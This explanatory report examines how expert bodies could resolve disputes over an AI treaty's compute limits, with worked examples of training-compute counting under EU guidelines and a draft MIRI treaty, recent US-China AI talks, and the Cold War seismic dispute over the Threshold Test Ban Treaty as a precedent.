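# Resolving technical disagreements over AI compliance evidence through expert bodies

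## What would an expert body be asked to settle?

In international disputes, an expert body is a panel, laboratory network, secretariat or single specialist that establishes or assesses technical facts that governments disagree about. Governments use such bodies in trade disputes, in nuclear safeguards and under the ban on chemical weapons. A treaty limiting AI development would probably need one too, because its limits would concern things that only specialists can measure, such as how much computation went into a model or what the finished model can do. No such treaty exists as of December 2026, but researchers have proposed several, and the older regimes give some idea of how a dispute under one might go.

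### A disputed training run

An AI model is a very large file of numbers. Developers produce those numbers in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process data for weeks and adjust the numbers slightly at each step. The size of a run is usually measured by its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. Each operation is roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. A treaty could also limit computing speed, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s), as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*, their survey of ways to enforce an AI agreement.

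Suppose a treaty bans any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. State A accuses state B of breaking it. A has satellite images of a data centre in B that draws about 10 megawatts, enough by Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion for around 10,000 chips of the H100 type, a widely used Nvidia design. Each of these can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best. A saw the cooling equipment running for 40 days and assumes that the chips reached 40% of their top speed, so it calculates:

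10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.40 × 3.46 million seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is well over the limit. B replies that its chips averaged only 30% of top speed and that the training run lasted 30 days, which gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the limit. B says that during the other ten days, the chips were running an already trained model on practice problems and adjusting it based on how well it did.

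This looks like a quarrel over a number. It contains at least four separate questions, and engineers can answer only some of them.

One question is what happened. Were there 10,000 chips in the building, did they all work on this model, and for how many days? Experts can find this out if someone lets them in or gives them the power records and machine logs. Without access, they can only infer the answer from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts and might miss smaller ones, so A's evidence is right at the limit of reliable detection. They also cite a catalogue by the research group Epoch AI, which covered only large and visible sites and located about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If B had used a smaller building, or several, A and B might have had to argue first about whether the data centre existed.

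Someone also has to decide how to measure, including whether 30% or 40% is the better figure for the chips' speed, whether to trust B's logs over an estimate from electricity use, and how large the error could be. These are all questions for experts, though the experts may well disagree.

If inspectors visit and accept everything B has said about its chips, ten more days at 30% add 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to B's own figure. The total is then 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is 4% over the limit. B's whole defence now depends on whether "training run" in the treaty includes the practice stage, a question that no measurement can settle. An engineer can testify that developers ordinarily regard such a stage as training, and a judge might find this helpful. But what the governments meant when they signed is a matter of treaty interpretation, which is for lawyers and judges to resolve, or for the governments themselves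 if they can agree on a clarification.

How to respond to a breach is even less of an engineering question. The other parties might demand that B delete the model, put inspectors in the building for a year, or only issue a warning for a 4% excess. A might leave the treaty. An expert can advise on little here beyond whether anyone could confirm the deletion.

Lawyers and diplomats therefore distinguish a technical finding, such as "The chips performed 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations over the 40 days, give or take 10%", from a legal conclusion, such as "B breached the treaty". An expert cannot draw this conclusion from the finding alone, because the true figure could lie anywhere between about 0.94 and 1.14 × 10²⁵, so B may have stayed within the limit even if all 40 days count. A legal rule called the standard of proof determines how sure a decision-maker must be before declaring a breach, and an expert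 who announces that B "went over" has chosen a standard without saying so.

The line between the two also depends on how the treaty is drafted. If an annex defined training compute to include every operation used to adjust a model's parameters, at any stage, the ten days would count and the experts would only have to add up the operations. More precise counting rules leave more of the work to engineers and less to lawyers. But developers keep changing how they train models, so a detailed annex may go out of date.

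### When the limit is an ability

A treaty could instead forbid models above a capability threshold, such as the ability to give serious help to someone building a weapon. Findings are much harder to separate from conclusions under this kind of rule. Experts could report that a model solved 14 of 20 problems in planning laboratory work. Whether that amounts to "serious help" is partly a judgement about biology and partly a judgement about the treaty's purpose, and it is hard to see who could make one without the other. A low score is also ambiguous, because the testers may not have done enough elicitation, which is the work of bringing out a model's best performance.

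The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief on how one party could check another's claims about its most advanced models, makes a similar distinction. It says that many properties of such models are hard to verify, even for the companies that build them. But it lists the amount of computing power, and how a developer divides it between training and running models, among the things outsiders could verify now or in the near future. On that view, an expert body could handle a dispute over compute more easily than one over a model's properties.

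Experts can assess only the evidence that a treaty lets them collect. Koopmanschap and Barten split an AI agreement into its rules, the institutions that enforce them and resolve disputes, and the technical means of checking compliance. They compared eight proposals on the technical part alone. Seven provide for on-site inspectors, and six for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a place that another party suspects. Only three include rerunning declared workloads, where a checker repeats computations the developer reported to see whether the results match. If A suspected B of forging its logs, rerunning workloads would probably be the most useful of the three measures.

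### Four forms of expert body

A treaty can involve experts through a standing secretariat, an advisory scientific panel, experts who assist a tribunal, or a neutral expert whose decision is binding. These arrangements differ mainly in what they produce and who has to act on it.

A technical secretariat is the permanent staff of a treaty organisation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has one, and so does the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban. A secretariat keeps a continuing record of states' declarations, inspection reports and measurements. Occasionally it reports a discrepancy to the member governments, which decide whether to call it a violation. In the example, a secretariat would have held B's declaration about the data centre before A complained, and perhaps a year of power readings to compare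 with the disputed 40 days. Experts who arrive after the accusation cannot recreate that record. However, states have to accept a permanent staff and permanent access even when no one has accused them of anything.

An advisory scientific panel writes assessments of what is known, for instance of how accurately one can infer training compute from electricity use, which governments are free to ignore. The European Union and the United Nations have each set up a panel on AI. The Scientific Advisory Board's brief is a fair example of such advice. It notes that its views are the board's independent assessment and not necessarily those of the UN. On one of its central subjects, checking built into the chips themselves, the board did not pick a side and reported expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. An honest panel can leave a disagreement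 unresolved in this way, which makes it useful for drafting a treaty or revising an annex but of little use to A and B, who need an answer about one building.

Courts, arbitrators and trade panels put questions to experts during a case, as World Trade Organization panels have done in disputes over food safety. The tribunal weighs the experts' answers with the other evidence before it rules. In principle, this is the clearest division of labour, with experts determining that the last ten days used 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and judges deciding whether those days count. In practice, judges who cannot follow the calculation may adopt an expert's conclusion in full or misread it.

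The remaining option is to let a neutral expert decide, and to agree beforehand that the decision is binding. Companies often put this into contracts for disputes over accounts or valuations. Among states, the 1960 Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan provides for a neutral expert, a highly qualified engineer, who makes final decisions on a fixed list of questions about dams and river flow. This ends the argument over the number, but if the expert gets it wrong, the error is final too. Even here, fact and law are not fully separate. The Indus list includes whether the design of a new hydroelectric plant meets criteria written into the treaty, so an engineer has to interpret the treaty's text. An AI treaty's drafters would create the same problem, perhaps without noticing, if they asked a neutral expert whether B "exceeded the threshold". They could avoid it by asking how many operations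 the chips performed between two dates.

A treaty could have a secretariat keep the record, a neutral expert settle the count, and a tribunal decide any remaining dispute about what the words mean.

### Where things stand in late 2026

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have only just begun to discuss AI with each other. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that the two governments had held a first dialogue on AI during a recent round of trade talks in the United States. President Xi Jinping was in Washington on a state visit that week, and he and President Donald Trump agreed to make the dialogue formal and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. AI is seventh of the eight points of agreement listed by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *中美达成八点成果共识*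 (2026).

In the government announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council expected it "in November 2026". Neither quoted passage mentions verification or experts. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not explain what would count as an incident ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what a government should do on receiving an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving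 notice, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. B's ten days raised the same problem. Experts could reconstruct an event in detail and still be unable to say whether B should have reported it, because nobody has defined "incident".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to discussing checking. In remarks on 10 November, reported by ChinaTechNews in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue and that the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary of the plans did not list testing, as EconoTimes noted. Exchanging methods is also a much smaller step than letting the other side use them on one's own models, though a future expert body would find its work easier if both countries already tested in the same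 way.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unconfirmed whether the promised session of the dialogue also took place that month. Bessent's account the next day, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions neither such a session nor verification. The achievement he stressed was an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how that will work, as Udinmwen noted at the end of the month in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

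Going further faces political resistance, at least in Washington. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, welcomed the September agreement but warned, in remarks quoted by Stan, that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He would presumably see a standing secretariat with inspectors in American data centres as such a drift. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow cited by EconoTimes, thought that cooperation might start much smaller, with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and that distrust could hinder even those.

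## How can two counts of the same training run differ?

States A and B both estimated training compute from the hardware. An engineer can also estimate it from the model's size and the amount of training data. Both methods are sound, but they often give different totals for the same run. Two engineers using the same method can also get different totals if they include different operations, and B's practice stage is only one of several they might disagree about.

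The European Union probably has the fullest official counting rules so far. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer takes on extra duties unless it can rebut that presumption. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to calculate this figure. The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission plans to revise them as technology changes, though as of 1 May 2026 its web page for them still listed only the July 2025 text.

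### Two formulas

The hardware method uses this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the top speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the average share of top speed that the chips reached. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

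An inspector can count the chips to check N, and can check L against timing records and H against the manufacturer's data sheet. U is harder to check. Engineers usually measure how many tokens (fragments of words) the model processes each second, work out how many operations per second this should take, and divide by the chips' top speed. A hardware estimate therefore often relies on the other kind of estimate.

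That other kind, the architecture method, has a well-known shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, gives the usual reason for the 6. For each token, the model makes a prediction in a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter. A backward pass then computes how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more, for a total of about six.

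The multiplier of 6 is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training AI models, puts it between 5 and 8 in most cases. The fuller formula in *ScAn-Bench* also has a term that grows with the length of text the model takes in at once, so the shortcut undercounts training on very long documents. The Commission tries to prevent this by allowing the shortcut only for models with far more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in their input. But a model with a billion parameters easily meets that condition even with a million tokens of input, so the restriction prevents little of the undercounting.

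The engineer can make a worse mistake with P. The shortcut is meant for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small share of their parameters on each token, so the engineer should count only those active parameters. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes further training of a published Chinese model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, with 200 billion tokens in one stage. As its name indicates, the model has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. Counting all the parameters gives 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP for that stage, while counting only the active ones gives 2.0 × 10²², about 23 times less.

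One of the European Commission's worked examples suggests how far apart the two methods can be. Model H is a language model with a billion parameters, trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation and arrived at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. For 6PD to give the same total, the model would have had to process about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the annex. The annex gives no token count for model H, so the reason is uncertain. The chips may have run at far below 50% utilisation, or the 370,000 hours may have included other work.

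### Which operations belong in the total

The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular anything that directly updates its parameters, so B's practice stage would count.

The rule also counts some computation outside the training run itself. If a developer trains on synthetic data (material generated by an AI model), the total includes the computation used to generate it, unless the data is publicly accessible. Rejected samples count too, so a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must include the computation for all 100. A developer who merges the weights (parameters) of several models, or starts from existing weights, must also include the computation used to train those weights.

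Developers may leave out several other things:

- tests of the finished model, and other purely diagnostic work
- failed experiments, and research that helped only by teaching the staff something
- the training of a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate, a technique known as distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as one that grades answers during training
- recomputation, in which the chips discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them.

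These rules are mostly sensible, but they leave a lot of room for legal argument. Rejected samples count and failed experiments in generating data do not, so the total depends on how a discarded batch is classified, and the evidence for that would mostly be the developer's own notes. The exception for public data is odder, because a developer could lower its count by publishing the data it generated. The Commission's reason for the exception is that it may be impossible to tell such data from other public material.

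Reused data raises a similar problem. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, trained models on hard problems by giving them the opening of a correct solution and letting them finish it. The openings came from earlier attempts, in some cases by a different model. The researchers included the compute used for those attempts when they compared their method with others. A developer close to a legal limit might argue that it had already run the attempts for another purpose, or that the openings were never training data, because training did not teach the model to imitate them. The Commission's general rule probably covers that compute anyway, but a treaty that referred only to "training compute" might not.

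The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted quite different rules. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also sets a limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, meaning any training after the first large run, and applies the same limit to any training of models that existed before the treaty. Its definition of a training run explicitly includes reinforcement learning, the method used in B's practice stage. Those ten days alone used 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 26 times the post-training limit.

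In some respects the MIRI rules are looser than the Commission's. They define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Generating data with another model does not do that, so a developer could argue that the compute used to generate synthetic data falls outside the limit. It is also unclear from the articles on definitions and training limits whether the compute for several post-training runs on one model is added together. If it is not, a developer could carry out ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each.

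The two texts also treat number formats differently. Chips can work with longer or shorter numbers, and an H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation once, whatever the format. The If Anyone Builds It draft uses the higher of two figures, the total number of operations or the equivalent number in the 16-bit format FP16. If only the 16-bit equivalent counted, a developer could halve its figure by switching to 8-bit operations. The draft does not specify how to convert between formats. If it weighted operations by their number of bits, as it does when it rates chips, a 32-bit operation would count as two, and the draft's total for a run in that format would be double the Commission's.

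### One run against a limit of 10²⁵

Take a dense model with 250 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens. The shortcut gives:

6 × (250 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) = 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The developer is 10% below the limit. Now suppose that 2 trillion of those tokens were synthetic and unpublished, and that they came from another model with 500 billion parameters. Generating text takes only forward passes, so the multiplier is 2:

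2 × (500 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the limit. This assumes the developer kept everything the larger model generated. If it kept one token in ten, generating the data took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice as much as the training. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026), which uses the same rule of thumb for forward passes, notes that such estimates do not exactly measure the computation the hardware performed. The actual amount depends on details such as padding, caching and how the work is divided among the chips.

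Someone could instead leave out the synthetic data but count recomputation. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, the multiplier rises from 6 to about 8 and the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵.

A rival expert might calculate the total from the hardware instead of the model. The developer used 16,000 chips, each with a top speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s, for 16.4 days. The chips would have performed 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations at 35% utilisation, or 1.01 × 10²⁵ at 45%.

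| How the expert counts | Total FLOP | Over 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| 6PD, training only | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 6PD plus generating the synthetic data | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 8PD, with recomputation but no data generation | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Hardware at 35% utilisation | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Hardware at 45% utilisation | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | Yes, by 1% |

The second row is correct under the Commission's rules, which count unpublished synthetic data but not recomputation. Nobody in this example lied or made an arithmetic mistake.

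The European Commission lets developers use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. Precise estimates are hard, especially before training ends, but a developer who reports 9.0 × 10²⁴ in good faith could have used anything from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. The Commission also asks for only two significant figures, which would round B's 1.04 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁵ and remove the whole excess. These rules may be good enough for deciding which companies should notify a regulator, but they look much too loose for a treaty under which one state accuses another, even if the treaty allowed for error with a guard band (a margin added to the limit). No margin for error would cover the synthetic data, because leaving it out is not a measurement error.

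### What evidence would settle it

The dispute over synthetic data and recomputation, like the one over B's last ten days, is about definitions, so settling it takes a counting annex or a legal ruling rather than better logs. Experts can make the ruling easier by reporting subtotals of 9.0 × 10²⁴ for training, 2.0 × 10²⁴ for generating data and 3.0 × 10²⁴ for recomputation. The judges can then add up the ones the treaty covers.

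Evidence can narrow the gap between 35% and 45% utilisation, because it is a dispute over measurement, but the experts first have to agree on what utilisation means. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering training data keeps dangerous biology out of a model, using models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. The runs used about 8.32PD, or 3.14 × 10²² FLOP, while the standard 6PD would give 2.26 × 10²². The difference came mainly from recomputation. The chips averaged 558 trillion operations per second, which is 56% of the manufacturer's top speed, or 70% of the highest speed testers have reached in practice. Leaving out the extra operations, as the Commission allows, lowers the 56% to about 41%. One expert could therefore put 56% into the hardware formula and another 41%, and both would be describing the same chips correctly.

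Utilisation also changes during a run. *EngGPT2* (2026), a developer's report on its own language model, gives 21% for the main training stage, 14% for a stage with long documents and 8% for the stage after that. The final post-training also works out at about 8%, because the chips spend much of their time generating text piece by piece and waiting for one another. State B's practice stage was work of this kind, but the calculation that put B 4% over the limit assumed 30% utilisation throughout. At 8%, the last ten days add 0.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP rather than 2.6 × 10²⁴, and B's total is 8.5 × 10²⁴, well within the limit even if every day counts.

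Logs of how many tokens the model processed at each step would settle most of this, as would a record of the number format. An expert who assumes 16-bit operations when the developer used 8-bit ones will have the wrong top speed for the chips. If the other side does not trust the logs, inspectors can rerun a segment. They take a copy of the model saved partway through training, run the declared code and data for a few hundred steps on chips they trust, count the operations and scale up to the whole run. They would also see how many parameters are active and whether the software recomputes anything. If the rerun produces the next saved copy, or something very close to it, the declared code and data are probably genuine. The If Anyone Builds It draft would make this fairly easy for the runs it permits between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, because governments would have to provide the training code and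 an estimate of the FLOP beforehand, and saved copies on request.

Two counts can differ because some of the records do not exist. *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition* (2026), a small project that trained models to read drawings of molecules, reports about 318 hours of logged training time over some 25 runs. Some early runs had no timing logs, and including them raises the estimate to 370 to 410 hours. The paper gives no figure for utilisation, partly because that would have required a verified number of chips. These researchers had no reason to hide anything, but a government that had lost a fifth of its records would find it hard to persuade an opponent that it was not hiding something.

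At present, regulators mostly have to trust what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU's rules, a US executive order (since revoked) and the UK's voluntary approach all relied on self-reported compute, with no independent technical way to check it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, suggest some outside sources: data from cloud companies that rent out chips, a register of large computing clusters, and protected channels for whistleblowers. They also want developers to report both a hardware count and a parameter-based count, so that regulators can ask about any large gap between the two. This takes little effort and would catch careless errors. It would be less effective against deliberate fraud than it seems, because the two figures will agree automatically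 if the developer calculates utilisation from the token count. An expert would want at least the number of chips and the running time to come from records kept by someone other than the developer.

The main way to find undeclared runs is to compare a developer's declared workloads with its chip capacity. Inspectors establish how many chips the developer has from sales records and on-site counts. The developer declares how the chips' time was used over the year, including time spent on training, experiments, serving customers and repairs. The declared hours should add up to the available hours, which for 16,000 chips is about 140 million chip-hours a year.

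Even a small unexplained gap can hide a training run at the limit. At 40% utilisation, those 16,000 chips need only about 18 days, or 5% of the year, to perform 10²⁵ operations. With 160,000 chips, half a percent of the year is enough. A developer could also hide a run without leaving a gap, by declaring training as customer service. Power readings can reveal that supposedly idle chips were busy, but they are weaker evidence of what the chips were doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's longer account of its proposal, would therefore have inspectors monitor the use of the chips directly, starting with whether they are training new models or running existing ones. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would instead have the chips keep count themselves and pass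 on "receipts" for the computation behind each result.

### Is compute the right thing to count?

State B might accept the count but reply that it is a poor measure of how dangerous its model is. Erben and colleagues partly agree. They conclude that capability is now less closely linked to the computation used in the first, largest stage of training, because developers gain a lot from later training stages, from synthetic data and from letting models reason for longer when someone uses them, which is not training at all. They also read the evidence as showing that compute is a poor guide to how well a model will do any single task, which is a problem for a treaty whose drafters worry about one or two particular abilities.

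The model that Chen and colleagues built on Qwen shows how much a little extra training can do. The final run cost less than $450,000 in chip time and raised the model's average score from 73.0 to 78.5, one point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on a set of benchmarks that included some of the developers' own. The stage with 200 billion tokens used about a fifth of what MIRI's post-training limit would allow. A limit on cumulative compute handles such cases better because it also counts Qwen's original training, but a company that downloads someone else's model will rarely have the records of how it was made.

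Scher and colleagues also concede that a fixed amount of compute produces more capable models as algorithms and data improve, so a limit that is safe when governments sign the treaty may not be safe a few years later. They propose setting the limit low and making it easy to change. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, the head of the treaty's secretariat can alter the limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it.

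Defenders of compute reply that no better measure is available. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model. Erben and colleagues call it the best available proxy for capability before a model's release, and the European Commission, which describes it as "an imperfect proxy", uses it for much the same reasons. But Erben and colleagues want a threshold only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, and they recommend raising the EU's to 10²⁶ because the present one covers too many. MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower than the one they recommend, because it is meant to stop training before anyone knows whether the resulting model is dangerous.

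The reply is more convincing for a filter than for a ban. A company that exceeds a filter's limit by 1% has to do some extra tests and may be able to show that its model is harmless, whereas a state that exceeds a ban's limit by the same amount has broken a treaty, whatever its model can do. Negotiators should probably worry about this when they choose the limit, but it is no reason for the experts who count the operations to change their answer.

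## What happened when states disputed a nuclear test limit?

No government has yet accused another of exceeding a compute limit. The closest precedent is probably the dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974. The treaty banned underground nuclear tests with a yield, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not consent to the treaty until 1990, but both governments said they were observing the limit. In the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding it.

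The limit was the result of bargaining, as *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could reply, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150, because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismologists expected that they could monitor any of these limits from outside the testing country.

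### From a seismic wave to a yield

An underground explosion sends out waves much as an earthquake does. Seismologists mainly use the P wave, a pulse of compression that travels through the deep Earth and usually reaches distant stations first. At each station they calculate its magnitude:

m = log₁₀(A / T) + B

A is the height of the wave in nanometres, T is the length of one cycle in seconds, and B corrects for distance. Stations disagree, so seismologists average many of them. They then convert the magnitude to a yield, Y, using a second formula:

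m = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

They find a and b from explosions whose yields they already know. The US government knew the yields of its own tests, most of them in Nevada, and of some French tests in the Sahara, but it knew the yields of very few Soviet tests.

This mattered because the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, possibly partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits the wave well. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan, and the Nevada formula overestimates its yield.

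Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a published formula for each site. In Nevada, a is 3.92 and b is 0.81. At Semipalatinsk, a is 4.45 and b is 0.75. An explosion of magnitude 6.1 then has a yield of:

- Nevada formula: 10^((6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81) ≈ 491 kilotons
- Semipalatinsk formula: 10^((6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75) ≈ 158 kilotons

An analyst who used the wrong formula would report a test at more than three times the limit. The right formula puts it only 5% over, but this result depends on the version used. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) has slightly different versions of both formulas. Its Nevada formula gives 392 kilotons, and its Semipalatinsk formula gives 139, which is under the limit. The Nevada figure is outside that formula's intended range,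 which is yields below 150 kilotons. Small errors in the magnitude also affect the result. With the first Semipalatinsk formula, an error of 0.1 changes the estimated yield by about a third.

American officials knew about this problem before they signed the treaty. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Officials therefore subtracted a "bias correction" from Soviet magnitudes. The argument in the 1980s was largely about how big the correction should be.

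### The charge of "likely" violations

In March 1987 President Reagan reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Some critics had already treated Soviet violations as a fact, including the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984).

The fullest public review of the evidence is *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office that advised Congress. It identifies two arguments for the charge. The first is that several Soviet tests had much larger seismic magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons. The second is that the largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan became markedly bigger about two years after the signing, as if Moscow had at first obeyed the limit and then stopped.

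Neither argument is strong. Geology could explain the larger magnitudes. Test sizes might have increased only because the Soviets had moved their biggest tests to Kazakhstan from the Arctic, and the same pattern had appeared there in the two years before the treaty.

Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, was among the scientists who disputed the charge. He concluded in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (Sykes, 1987) that most estimates of Soviet yields had been too high. Sykes and colleagues also recalculated the yields of the six largest tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. They combined P waves with surface waves where they could, because surface waves mostly bypass the hot rock under Nevada. The results ranged from 140 to 161 kilotons and averaged 149.7, about what one would expect if the Soviets were testing up to the limit. Outsiders could do this work because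 the United States had published enough of its own yields to establish the Nevada formula (Evernden and Marsh, 1987).

The calculation depends heavily on a bias correction of 0.35. If the correction were 0.25, a test that Sykes estimated at 150 kilotons would come out at about 200 based on P waves alone. The government kept its formula secret, so outsiders could not check the correction it used. But its scientific panels repeatedly advised it to use a larger one, and it raised the correction several times in the decade before 1988. Each increase lowered the official yield estimates for earlier tests.

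The congressional Office of Technology Assessment found that, depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 were estimated at above 150 kilotons, as were about the same number of American tests. If a country sets off many bombs at exactly 150 kilotons, about half the estimates will be above that. Statistical studies of the whole series, including some by the American weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, found a pattern consistent with compliance. Livermore's support is significant because it mainly designed bombs and had little reason to excuse the Soviets. The congressional study is somewhat less independent of the dissenters, since Sykes sat on its advisory panel, though so did a former director of the CIA.

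### How far off could an estimate be?

Seismologists described the accuracy of their yield estimates with an error factor. A factor of 2 means the true yield should lie between half and twice the estimate 95% of the time.

| Method | Error factor | Range for an estimate of 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| US practice in the mid-1980s | 2 | 75–300 |
| Several kinds of seismic wave combined | about 1.5 | 100–225 |
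| The same, at a calibrated test site | 1.3 | 115–195 |

A Defense Department official told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. The claim was true but misleading, because 300 was at the top of the range of uncertainty. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below. The chance of three such tests in a row all being measured that low was about one in 64,000.

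These odds apply only to random error, which differs from test to test. A state that wants to cheat cannot rely on random error, since the next estimate may be too high. Systematic error, such as that caused by a wrong bias correction, pushes every estimate in the same direction. If Soviet scientists had known that Washington's correction was too large, they could have exceeded the limit every time with little risk of detection. Averaging estimates from more stations does not remove an error common to all of them, but calibration can.

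The required accuracy also changed during the dispute. In 1974 American officials considered a factor of 2 good enough. By the late 1980s the Reagan administration wanted a factor of 1.3, the figure it claimed for its own preferred system. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a wider test ban used verification as a pretext. They are hardly neutral, since Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet site, and van der Vink had directed the congressional study. But the changing standard supports their argument.

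In an understanding sent to the Senate with the treaty in 1976, the two governments agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations about them. Officials called this the "whoops" clause. It covered errors in predicting a bomb's yield, but not errors in measuring the yield from seismic data. It also did not define "slight", and provided only for talks between the two governments. No neutral expert body had the job of estimating a disputed yield.

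An AI treaty would need such a clause less for a compute limit, because a developer can count operations during a run and stop before reaching the limit. It might need one for a capability threshold, because developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do.

### Measuring at each other's test sites

The treaty's drafters had foreseen the calibration problem. A protocol required each country to disclose the yields of two tests for every geologically distinct testing area, but only after ratification. Senators withheld consent to ratification partly because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough, and without their consent the United States could not get the data that would have improved the measurements. The two countries finally exchanged the data in June 1988, but the protocol gave neither side a way to check the other's figures.

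The Reagan administration wanted to measure all large Soviet tests on site with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The expanding shock wave crushes and short-circuits more and more of the cable, and instruments on the surface record how quickly the intact part shortens. Engineers then calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. This method avoids the problem of the deep rock under the site, but it requires foreign engineers at every test and careful surveying. An error of one metre in the distance to the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

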